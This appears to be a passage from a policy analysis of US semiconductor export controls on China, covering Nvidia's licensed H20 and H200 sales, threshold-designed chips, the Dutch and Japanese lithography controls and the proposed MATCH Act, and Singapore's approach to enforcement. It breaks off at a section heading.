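Fast memory is valuable for running a trained model (inference). A chatbot writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to read much of the model from memory each time. So the H20, which had fast memory but less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, was good for serving users but poor for training.

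Raimondo had promised to act within a day to restrict chips redesigned to stay under the limits, but the government took sixteen months to restrict the H20. On April 9, 2025, it told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export license, as did any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, but it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth and took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). A chip designed for one market loses most of its value when that market closes, although Nvidia found a customer outside China for about $650 million of H20s.

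### Licenses for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration changed its mind and began granting H20 licenses in August 2025. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15 percent or more of the revenue in return. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, accepted similar terms for its own China chip.

The legal basis for the arrangement was weak because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a license application. Officials never put the arrangement into a regulation, so there was no text to challenge. The 15 percent payment to the Treasury also did nothing to keep H20 chips out of military laboratories, so it did not make selling them any less dangerous. If the chips were safe to sell, the government had no reason to hold them back.

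The licenses produced little revenue to share. Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers based in China for the quarter that ended in July. In late August, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said H20 sales might bring in as much as $5 billion the next quarter if geopolitical issues receded, but she left them out of the forecast (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia eventually sold about $60 million of H20s under the licenses, 15 percent of which is $9 million.

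By then the obstacle was the Chinese government. After members of the US Congress proposed mandatory security features in exported chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which Nvidia denied. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the conditions of its approval to buy Mellanox, a networking company. The regulator said Nvidia had done so by offering Chinese customers degraded products, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

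### The January 2026 rule step by step

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, with 25 percent going to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned that announcement into a rule, effective January 15. To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to get through these steps:

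1. **The chip.** Its TPP must be below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 fits with room to spare. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000, only just fits, which suggests that officials drew the ceilings around chips they had already decided to allow. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. As Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, this shuts out designs made solely for export, so nobody can use this route for another H20.
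2. **The route.** The exporter must ship from the United States to a user in China or Macau. Shipments from a third country still face a presumption of denial, and so do sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Tencent can hope for H200s in Shenzhen but not for a data center in Osaka.
3. **American supply.** The exporter certifies that the sale will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips or use up factory capacity needed for such orders.
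4. **Volume.** The combined TPP sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the combined TPP of the same product shipped to users in the United States since it went on sale. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users, it could send 300,000 to China. China can therefore never get more than a third of the two countries' total.
5. **Customers.** Military and intelligence users may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer has to describe its physical security and how it checks its own customers. A buyer that rents out the chips must also undertake not to pass on model weights trained on them to anyone the license application does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing such a model openly, as Alibaba often does with its Qwen models.
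6. **Testing.** Before each shipment, an independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample there and confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

BIS can still refuse an exporter that meets every condition, and one that doesn't supply the certifications goes back to the presumption of denial.

The testing step also raises revenue. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so testing them in an American laboratory requires importing them. On January 14 the White House put a 25 percent tariff on imported chips in the same performance range, with exemptions for those meant for American data centers, research, startups and several other domestic uses. The tariff therefore falls mainly on chips headed abroad. Because the government collects it on import, it avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, at least in form. Verifying that H200s are genuine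 adds only modestly to national security, and making the chips subject to the tariff may have been at least as useful to the officials who wrote the rule.

### What Nvidia sold and what Beijing let in

BIS granted the first H200 licenses in February 2026, and by late April Nvidia had earned nothing from them. The scale of the applications became public only in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reported that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. BIS had predicted about 100 extra applications a year, which did not indicate how many chips they would cover.

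The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, they included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as companies with alleged military backing. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies were getting more than 30 percent of the chips, and doubted that Commerce had done a serious security review. Being on the Pentagon's list does not by itself make a company a military end user under the export regulations, so the approvals may have been lawful. But the fifth step seems to serve little purpose if Commerce gives the listing so little weight.

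Few of the chips had shipped. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the committee's records mark the approved orders as "not shipped". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. In August Nvidia still assumed no revenue from data center processors in China for the next quarter, but it then took in $2.4 billion. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200, and that Nvidia did not say how much came from the H200.

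China's government limited the purchases. It told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy small quantities for training models, and wanted them to put Chinese processors first for inference. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites sources who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even at $20,000 apiece, 600,000 chips would be worth $12 billion, five times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sold or the sources' number is too high.

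On November 17 Kress told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that she gave no reason. The most vocal advocate of the China trade, Jensen Huang, had lost his job as chief executive the week before, and BIS had announced its rule on overseas data centers the previous day. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Beijing's import limits had already removed much of the commercial reason to sell there.

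### Whether designing to the threshold defeats the control

Nvidia's China business now depends on chips that need no license. After the H20 restriction, it launched the RTX 6000D, a workstation card with ordinary memory instead of high-bandwidth memory. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the card's memory bandwidth was 1,398 gigabytes a second, just under the US limit of 1,400. Large Chinese buyers thought it too expensive for its performance and hoped that Washington would allow something better. When that hope faded, they turned to the card's successor, the RTX Pro 5500, which performs about as well. According to The Indian Express article *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*, the three companies ordered more than 3 million cards at about $11,400 each.

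Critics say orders on that scale prove that chips designed to a threshold defeat the purpose of the control. The United States wants to limit how much AI computing power China has, but BIS scores chips one at a time, so a buyer can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. There is some evidence for this. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* reports that, in early tests by ByteDance and others, large numbers of linked RTX Pro 5500s could pretrain small AI models. Pretraining is the most computation-heavy stage of building a model. Chinese orders had by then passed 10 million cards, against planned production of 6 million over one to two years. Although the card is a desktop product, Nvidia had also been developing a server rack to hold 256 of them, a project now on hold while the company waits for guidance from both governments.

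One defense of these products is that a government sets a threshold to tell exporters what they may sell. US officials could have required a license for every AI chip going to China. They chose a number instead, knowing that companies would design to it, and a company that had to guess at the purpose behind the number would have no rule to follow. The weaker chips also cost the buyer more, because it needs more chips, electricity and engineers to get the same result. Chinese companies have turned to server makers for help with the RTX Pro 5500's limited memory. Kessler also defended the H200 sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", meaning that they would keep customers on Nvidia's hardware and software instead of Huawei's. Beijing's reluctance to let the chips in suggests that Chinese officials find this argument plausible.

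The strength of the objection depends on the chip. It holds for the H800, as BIS in effect conceded by rewriting the rule. The 2022 control applied only to chips that met both of its tests, so Nvidia could design a chip to fail whichever test mattered least to its customers. The H20 was a harder case because the cut in performance did hurt training, the main worry in 2023, but left inference almost unaffected. In both cases the mistake was in what BIS chose to measure. Nvidia knows its chips better than BIS does and can expect to keep selling them until officials catch up, which took about a year with the A800 and longer with the H20.

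The January 2026 rule closes some of these gaps with a second ceiling for memory, a ban on export-only designs and a cap on volume. But those conditions apply only to chips strong enough to need a license. An exporter can still design a weaker chip purely for China and sell as many as it can make, so long as no forbidden user or use is involved. If the worry is the total computing power China gets, a volume cap would make as much sense for 6 million RTX Pro 5500s as it does for the H200.

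### Labs that refuse more than the law requires

OpenAI never offered ChatGPT in China, but developers there could use its models through the API. In June 2024 it emailed them to say it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting July 9. No export control required this. Under BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software, a US company could lawfully serve most ordinary Chinese customers. OpenAI gave little explanation beyond citing its existing list of supported countries, though a few weeks earlier it had reported that covert influence campaigns, some from China, were using its models. Chinese companies could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud. Alibaba, Baidu and the Beijing lab Zhipu quickly offered the affected developers free usage or help switching.

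Anthropic had barred users in China, but Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025, it began refusing any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a country it does not support, wherever the customer operates. BIS already applied a parent-company test to advanced chips, and Anthropic applied a similar test to a service that the government had not controlled.

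Anthropic said it made the change because Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and because those companies could use its models in work for the Chinese military or train their own models on its output. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Accepting that loss is some evidence that the stated reasons were sincere, though Anthropic also benefits if rivals can't learn from its models.

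Critics objected that ownership is a crude test of risk, since it excludes a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore along with a military contractor. They also pointed out that refused customers can switch to Chinese labs, which gain revenue and experience from them. Zhipu announced a migration offer for Claude users almost immediately. The tone caused offense inside Anthropic too. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left for Google DeepMind that autumn, cited the company's description of China as an adversarial nation as one of his reasons.

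The policy doesn't seem to have achieved its technical aim either, since Anthropic has continued to warn that Chinese labs copy its models through distillation. Checking who owns a corporate customer does little to stop someone who hides their identity. The policy also won little goodwill in Washington, where the Commerce Department put Anthropic's own models under an export control nine months later.

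Chip suppliers overcomply too, often shortly before a rule changes. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported on November 9 that Nvidia was holding overseas cloud partners to a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use. A week later, BIS announced almost the same threshold for overseas data centers. Nvidia has also built software that can show which country a chip is running in. It offers this to customers as an option but opposes a bill that would make such checks compulsory.

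## Supplier states that adopt some controls and refuse others

ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, answers first to the Dutch government, which can choose how much of an American export control to adopt, whereas Nvidia answers directly to the US government. Since 2019 the Netherlands has adopted many of the American controls, one class of machine at a time, and Japan has done much the same for its toolmakers. Neither country has agreed to stop all sales of older advanced machines to China, or to stop its companies from servicing machines that Chinese factories already own. The MATCH Act, a bill that the US Congress looks likely to pass in December 2026, would make both countries choose between matching the American rules and coming under US licensing.

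### What the older machines can do

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly:

line width = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k is a factor that engineers cannot reduce below 0.25. ASML's standard extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives them a limit of about 10 nanometers. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometer light and focus it through a film of water, which raises the aperture to 1.35. Their limit is about 36 nanometers. Most of the dispute between the US and Dutch governments concerns these immersion machines.

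A factory that has only immersion machines can still make finer patterns by splitting one pattern across several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. The exposures must line up, so the machine's overlay (the error with which it places one layer over another) has to be small. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend AI processors on DUV machines. According to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, industry insiders think only about 40 percent of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the usual 80 percent. SMIC therefore needs about two wafers to get as many good chips as a normal process gets from one, and each wafer takes more exposures.

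### The Dutch steps from 2019 to 2025

The first step required no new law, because EUV machines already needed an export license. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese chipmakers bought DUV machines instead.

In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring a license for ASML's NXT:2000i and its more advanced immersion machines, setting the cutoff at an overlay of 1.5 nanometers. That October BIS unilaterally extended controls to the next two models down, the 1970i and 1980i, using its zero threshold for US content to claim jurisdiction because they contain some American parts. According to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, which carries a Reuters report, members of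 the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty, while ASML struggled to get licenses from two governments.

In September 2024, after BIS updated its regulations, the Dutch government adopted the American control on two models of ASML's DUV lithography machines as its own license requirement, borrowing the American wording on lithography. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for Dutch security, because technical progress had made it riskier to export these machines. The same week, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told a conference in New York that Chinese companies would be able to make 7-nanometer, 5-nanometer and possibly even 3-nanometer chips with DUV machines, though with worsening results and at a loss. According to Techzine's *Dutch government ‘harmonizes’ ASML restrictions with US*, ASML expected little change to its business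 because the two models already needed a license.

In 2025 the Dutch government added certain measuring and inspection equipment to its list, with effect from April 1.

### What the Netherlands got in return

When the Netherlands put the 1970i and 1980i on its own control list, BIS's zero threshold stopped applying to ASML's exports of them. BIS applied a similar idea more widely in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking machines that merely contain a US-derived chip. It exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A tool shipped from Singapore to a listed Chinese factory could therefore need a US license when the same tool shipped from Japan did not.

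Under this bargain, the Netherlands gave way to the United States on which machines to control but still decides whether to license each sale. A Dutch minister can grant a license that American officials would refuse, and the Dutch parliament can question the minister about it. ASML deals with one regulator instead of two. The United States gets Dutch customs officers and courts to enforce the control, and doesn't have to defend a claim to jurisdiction over a Dutch machine that rests on one chip inside it.

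Dutch control over licensing seems to have mattered in practice. According to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of ASML's immersion exports. Many of the later machines must have had Dutch licenses, because by then the requirement covered the 1970i, the 1980i and all more advanced models.

It is harder to say how much the December 2024 exclusion rewarded alignment. In July 2024 the United States told allies that it might extend the foreign direct product rule to companies like ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, if they kept shipping to China. Tokyo Electron's shares fell nearly 7.5 percent. Both governments pushed back, and the next round of restrictions left their companies out, as TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese vendor of export-compliance software, describes. In September a senior US official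 still said that Washington preferred diplomacy but would not exclude using the rule, according to Fortune (2024). Perhaps the Biden administration would have avoided a fight with two close allies whatever controls they had adopted. For the 1970i and 1980i, though, the link is explicit, because the exemption depends on the exporting country's own control list.

The bargain is vulnerable because it rests on a BIS regulation, and the Netherlands has no treaty or agreement that stops BIS or Congress from removing the exclusion.

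### Japan's version

Japan announced its restrictions on March 31, 2023, a few weeks after the Dutch announced theirs. The Washington Times (2023) reported that they would affect products from ten companies, including Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Screen Holdings. Since July 2023 these companies have needed a license to export 23 kinds of equipment. The list covers more steps of chipmaking than the Dutch one because Japanese companies make machines for cleaning wafers and for depositing and etching thin layers, as well as for lithography. The rule applies to exports in general and does not name China, though the procedure is easier for some 40 friendly countries.

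Japan has added to these controls since then. Hamamoto (2026) counts four rounds of tightening in less than three years: the original 23 items, a group of critical and emerging technologies in May 2025, an overhaul that October of the controls that supplement the main list, and a rule in February 2026 on equipment containing a type of reprogrammable chip. Thomson Reuters' *Japan updates export control regulations* (2025) also lists a duty to report some technology transfers in advance among that winter's changes, and presents most of the changes as following international regimes.

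Japan, like the Netherlands, has adopted its own controls and kept licensing decisions in the hands of its own government. It also faced pressure from China, which threatened in 2024 to retaliate if Japan tightened its controls further.

### The refusal to stop servicing

ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance. The Netherlands and Japan allow this even for machines they would no longer let the companies sell. BIS's 2022 rule on US persons prevents American companies from doing the same, so KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials have withdrawn from factories where their Dutch and Japanese rivals still work. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* estimates that servicing in China can provide up to 25 percent of a toolmaker's income.

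Techzine reported in 2024 that the Netherlands had departed from US policy several times under Prime Minister Mark Rutte, but only over ASML's freedom to maintain and repair machines in China. Restricting that servicing is probably the American request that a supplier state finds hardest to accept. A ban on new sales means losing future orders, but a ban on servicing also means abandoning customers who bought their machines lawfully and have service contracts. China made such a ban harder to accept in 2026 with decrees that threaten foreign companies with heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

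The Dutch government has also declined to ban sales of immersion lithography machines outright. It prefers to judge applications case by case and thinks export controls work best when countries adopt them voluntarily, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

### What the MATCH Act would change

Lawmakers from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes its two main prohibitions. The first would ban shipments of immersion lithography machines to anywhere in China, whoever the buyer is. A committee amendment removed a similar ban on a type of etching tool. The second would cover all factories, subsidiaries and affiliates of five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and Hua Hong).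 Toolmakers would need a license to supply or service these facilities, with a presumption of denial.

Naming companies is meant to close a gap in present controls, which depend mostly on what an individual factory makes. Supporters of the bill say a company can buy equipment for a factory making older chips and later move it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

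Allies would get time to adopt the same rules first. US departments would have 60 days after enactment to list the equipment and facilities. The US government would have 150 days to negotiate equivalent controls with the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers. If that failed, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their machines through the foreign direct product rule. The Senate text allows an extension of up to 90 days (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The full extension would bring the negotiating period to 240 days, which is probably why some reports give the deadline as eight months.

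The Netherlands could therefore still do what it did in 2024 and keep licensing in Dutch hands by adopting the American control, but it would now have to adopt the parts it has refused for years. Issuing its own licenses for immersion machines would give the Netherlands little discretion if the rule required the minister to refuse nearly all of them. The bill would also write the controls into statute, so no president could relax them alone, and a Dutch prime minister would have less to negotiate about in Washington.

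The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill after an April 22 session on 22 bills, most of them on export controls. It then stalled until November, when the scandal that led to Jensen Huang briefly losing his job at Nvidia strengthened every proposal to restrict chip sales to China. On November 12 three House committee chairmen called for Congress to pass it through the annual defense authorization act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, gave his consent on December 3. As of December 5 neither chamber had voted on the final package. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so this one has a good chance of passing. President Trump could still object, and Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China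 hawks* describes a possible showdown between him and lawmakers of both parties.

The negotiators softened the text on servicing. ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines, whereas earlier versions would have stopped them. The size of this concession is unclear because the Senate bill already relied on licenses, with a policy of denying them. The only change may be in how officials treat applications.

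### How The Hague, Brussels and Tokyo responded

Dutch ministers were lobbying in Washington by June. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes a second visit soon after the first, which seemed to leave the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, mainly annoyed. European governments had hoped for months that Trump's relaxed attitude to chip exports would stop the bill. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, which carries a Politico report, quotes an industry representative who thinks the Europeans reacted too late.

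In November the Dutch objections became public and frequent. The government told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On November 26 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the restrictions went much too far and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He mainly wanted the act removed from the defense bill, because its inclusion there made it far more likely to pass soon. The next day ten Dutch lawmakers submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the act's extraterritorial provisions (Xinhua, 2026, *Roundup*).

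The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, delivered the same message in Beijing on November 25. His joint declaration with his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, reaffirmed that the two countries would keep consulting on export controls. That was useful to China, and it probably did not help the Netherlands with American lawmakers who suspect allies of putting sales first.

Sjoerdsma raised the bill with the other EU trade ministers on November 30. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said afterwards that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective and had "no leakage". Mediafax's *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* says he had given the same message to the US trade representative and to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Digi24 reports that he asked ministers at the meeting to be discreet to avoid provoking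 Washington. The French trade minister told Bloomberg that all EU instruments remained available, and some Europeans have proposed using the EU's blocking statute, which bars companies from complying with specified foreign sanctions.

The American concession on servicing did not change the Dutch position. tradingcenter.it's *ASML, l’Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act* reports that on December 4 Sjoerdsma confirmed that the government still wanted to stop the bill and, if it passed, would look at how to resist its application. This position follows from the 2024 bargain, which had moved this kind of decision from Washington to the Netherlands. Requiring an American license for each repair would move it back, even if officials granted every application.

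That day the cabinet also sent a letter to Congress, as the lower house of parliament had already done. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill extremely unwise and, given the existing rules and agreements, unnecessary. ASML's machines are indispensable to chipmakers, including American ones, which gives the Dutch strong leverage. According to Omroep Brabant's *Ook kabinet stuurt Amerikanen brandbrief over beperkingen ASML*, Jetten would not say whether he would use it, but ruled nothing out. He planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15. The White House had told European officials that the bill was Congress's idea, and the bill's lead sponsor, Senator Pete Ricketts, had told Politico he would not change it to protect European industry.

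Japan has been much quieter, although its companies are also at risk. Tokyo Electron's shares fell more than 12 percent on November 25 and recovered about 4 percent the next day. *Tokyo Electron Aktie* (2026) attributes the drop partly to the American plans and partly to doubts about spending on AI. Japan may be staying quiet as a tactic, since negotiating in private worked for it in 2024. The sales ban also falls mainly on ASML, which makes most of the world's immersion machines, so Japan can let the Dutch argue against it and benefit if they succeed.

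### What ASML sells to China

Both sides in the dispute cite ASML's dependence on China, but they use different percentages. For 2025, IO+ puts China's share of revenue at 33 percent and Zhang puts it at 29.1 percent, probably because ASML publishes one measure for sales of new machines and another for all sales, including service. Service income comes from machines all over the world, so in years when China buys heavily, its share of new machine sales is higher than its share of all sales. In 2024, China accounted for about 40 percent of new machine sales and about 36 percent of all sales.

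| Period | China's share | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 15% | machine sales |
| 2024 | 40% | machine sales |
| 2025 | 33% | probably machine sales |
| 2025 | 29.1% | all sales |
| January to September 2026 | 19% | all sales |

ASML expects about 20 percent for all of 2026. The share has fallen since 2024 on either measure, but a share can also fall because sales elsewhere grow, as they have during the AI boom.

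Estimates of what the act would cost ASML also differ because they count different losses. ASML's service revenue from China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, at most about 4 percent of its 2025 revenue. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent. His estimate must also include lost machine sales, which makes sense if factories won't buy machines that nobody may maintain. JPMorgan estimates a 10 percent cut in 2028 revenue, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). IO+ puts the most that ASML could lose at $9 billion, roughly its entire business in China.

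### Whether the gaps defeat the controls

The case for the bill starts from the number of machines China has. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese factories had at least 340 DUV machines by late 2026, more than double the total at the end of 2023. That fits with imports of about 90 immersion machines a year. IO+ puts China's purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion. China made these purchases while the Dutch and Japanese controls were in force, and mostly in compliance with them. Šefčovič can therefore be right that European companies obey the rules and nothing has leaked, even if the rules permit enough sales to leave the large gap that the bill's sponsors object to.

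In *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a Washington think tank, makes the strategic argument for cutting off China's supply of immersion lithography machines. He thinks lithography is the part of chipmaking that China would find hardest to replace, and that if China keeps importing machines at the recent rate, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in making AI chips within a decade. ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates that in October 2026 China had chips of its own design equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100s, while the United States had more than 30 million. Brown thinks a cutoff would preserve much of that lead into the 2030s. His projection assumes that imports will continue at their peak, and China's falling share of ASML's sales gives some reason to doubt this. A ban on sales would also take time to hurt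 CXMT and YMTC, which have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

Opponents reply that total bans speed up Chinese substitutes. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking tools sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Wang (2026), in *China's chip-equipment push starts to weigh on Japanese suppliers*, reports that the combined China sales of five large Japanese toolmakers fell 12 percent in the year to March 2026. Lower income from China would also leave Western and Japanese companies with less money for the research that keeps them ahead.

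These figures show that substitution is happening, but not that bans cause it. China's suppliers grew over years in which foreign companies could still sell it most kinds of tool, and Beijing wants a domestic industry whatever the Netherlands does. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, draws the opposite conclusion from the same trend, arguing that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out. The objection from substitution is also weakest for immersion lithography machines, the bill's main targets. Chinese etching and deposition machines are close to the level that advanced chips require, but China has no domestic lithography machine known to be in volume production that could replace ASML's immersion models. A ban on those models would leave Chinese chipmakers with the ones they already own for at least some years.

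A ban on immersion sales would still affect much more than AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometer chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it needs new DUV machines to make more. Dutch licensing officials can in principle distinguish a factory making these chips from one making Ascend processors. But the same immersion machine can be used for either, and officials can't easily find out what it is being used for two years later.

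The effect of a servicing ban is harder to predict. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year without the makers' engineers and parts, and IO+ reports that yields would start to degrade within 12 to 18 months. But ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their service engineers in China, and those engineers would still be there to work for whoever paid them. Parts are a bigger problem. The laser that produces the light in a DUV machine wears out, and the main suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to replace these suppliers. It is also unclear whether the bill would stop Gigaphoton from delivering.

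The ban could also help China learn how the machines work. A lithography specialist who writes as Lithos Graphein told Hindustan Times that ASML's machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and study their data. While ASML services the machines, its employees are inside the factories, and the Dutch government can threaten to withdraw them. It would lose that leverage by carrying out the threat, which is a reason to keep servicing under license. Who issues the license matters less than both governments seem to think.

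## States that host data centers and cooperate without adopting the controls

The Netherlands can bargain over export controls because American chipmakers need ASML's machines. Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates mainly buy and host American chips, so they have less bargaining power. But the United States needs their help, since its officials cannot inspect a data center in Johor or read a Singaporean company's shipping papers without local consent. Host states have generally offered some of that help to keep access to chips, and most have not adopted the American rules in their own law.

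### Singapore's formula

In February 2025, American politicians were asking whether the Chinese lab DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament that month that any of 200 countries could issue its own export rules, and that Singapore had no legal duty to enforce them (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Oral Reply to Supplementary Question*, 2025). Singapore does enforce controls that groups of states have agreed on, such as those of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Balakrishnan, who wanted to be able to state the same position in Beijing and Washington, added that Singapore would act against companies that used its good name to evade unilateral controls "that apply to them".

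US rules can bind a company in Singapore without binding Singapore's government. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), the government expects companies to take such rules into account, and its customs service helps foreign counterparts as far as Singaporean law permits. In an April circular, *Export Controls on Advanced Semiconductor and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Technologies* (2025), Singapore Customs told traders the same and advised them to check their customers.

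In practice, Singapore prosecutes false statements about exports and leaves enforcement of the export controls to the United States. According to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement* (2025), prosecutors charged three people that February over servers whose stated final destination, Malaysia, may have been false. Ordinary fraud law allowed these charges, but it only covers deception, so it would not apply to a company that openly rented chips in Singapore to Alibaba.

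The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and large Nvidia customer, has tested this approach. Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, in February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers. The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reports that in June the government let officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) check Megaspeed's goods, documents and end-use compliance on site. In February 2026 the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, had committed offenses over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed continues, and the company denies that it helped anyone evade US controls.

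The US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on November 23, 2026. The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that Singapore was working on a way for the United States to enforce them itself. According to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, he also said Singapore had asked the Americans for information and had not received all of it.

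Singapore declines to adopt the American controls but lets American officials check compliance on its territory. This is a considerable concession, because states usually insist on controlling enforcement on their own soil. Still, the arrangement lets Singapore tell China that it has imposed no restrictions of its own on Chinese companies. The Netherlands did almost the reverse, adopting the American controls so that its own officials could apply them.

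Inspections in Singapore have limited reach, however. Nvidia booked 22 percent of its sales to Singapore, but customers there used only about 1 percent of its chips, according to 2025 figures in The Straits Times. Wong said that the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations elsewhere. Singapore can track chips in its own data centers but has little information about the rest. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said on November 27 that Singapore needed evidence from other governments because it could not investigate in their countries (The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026)).

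### From three tiers to five named countries

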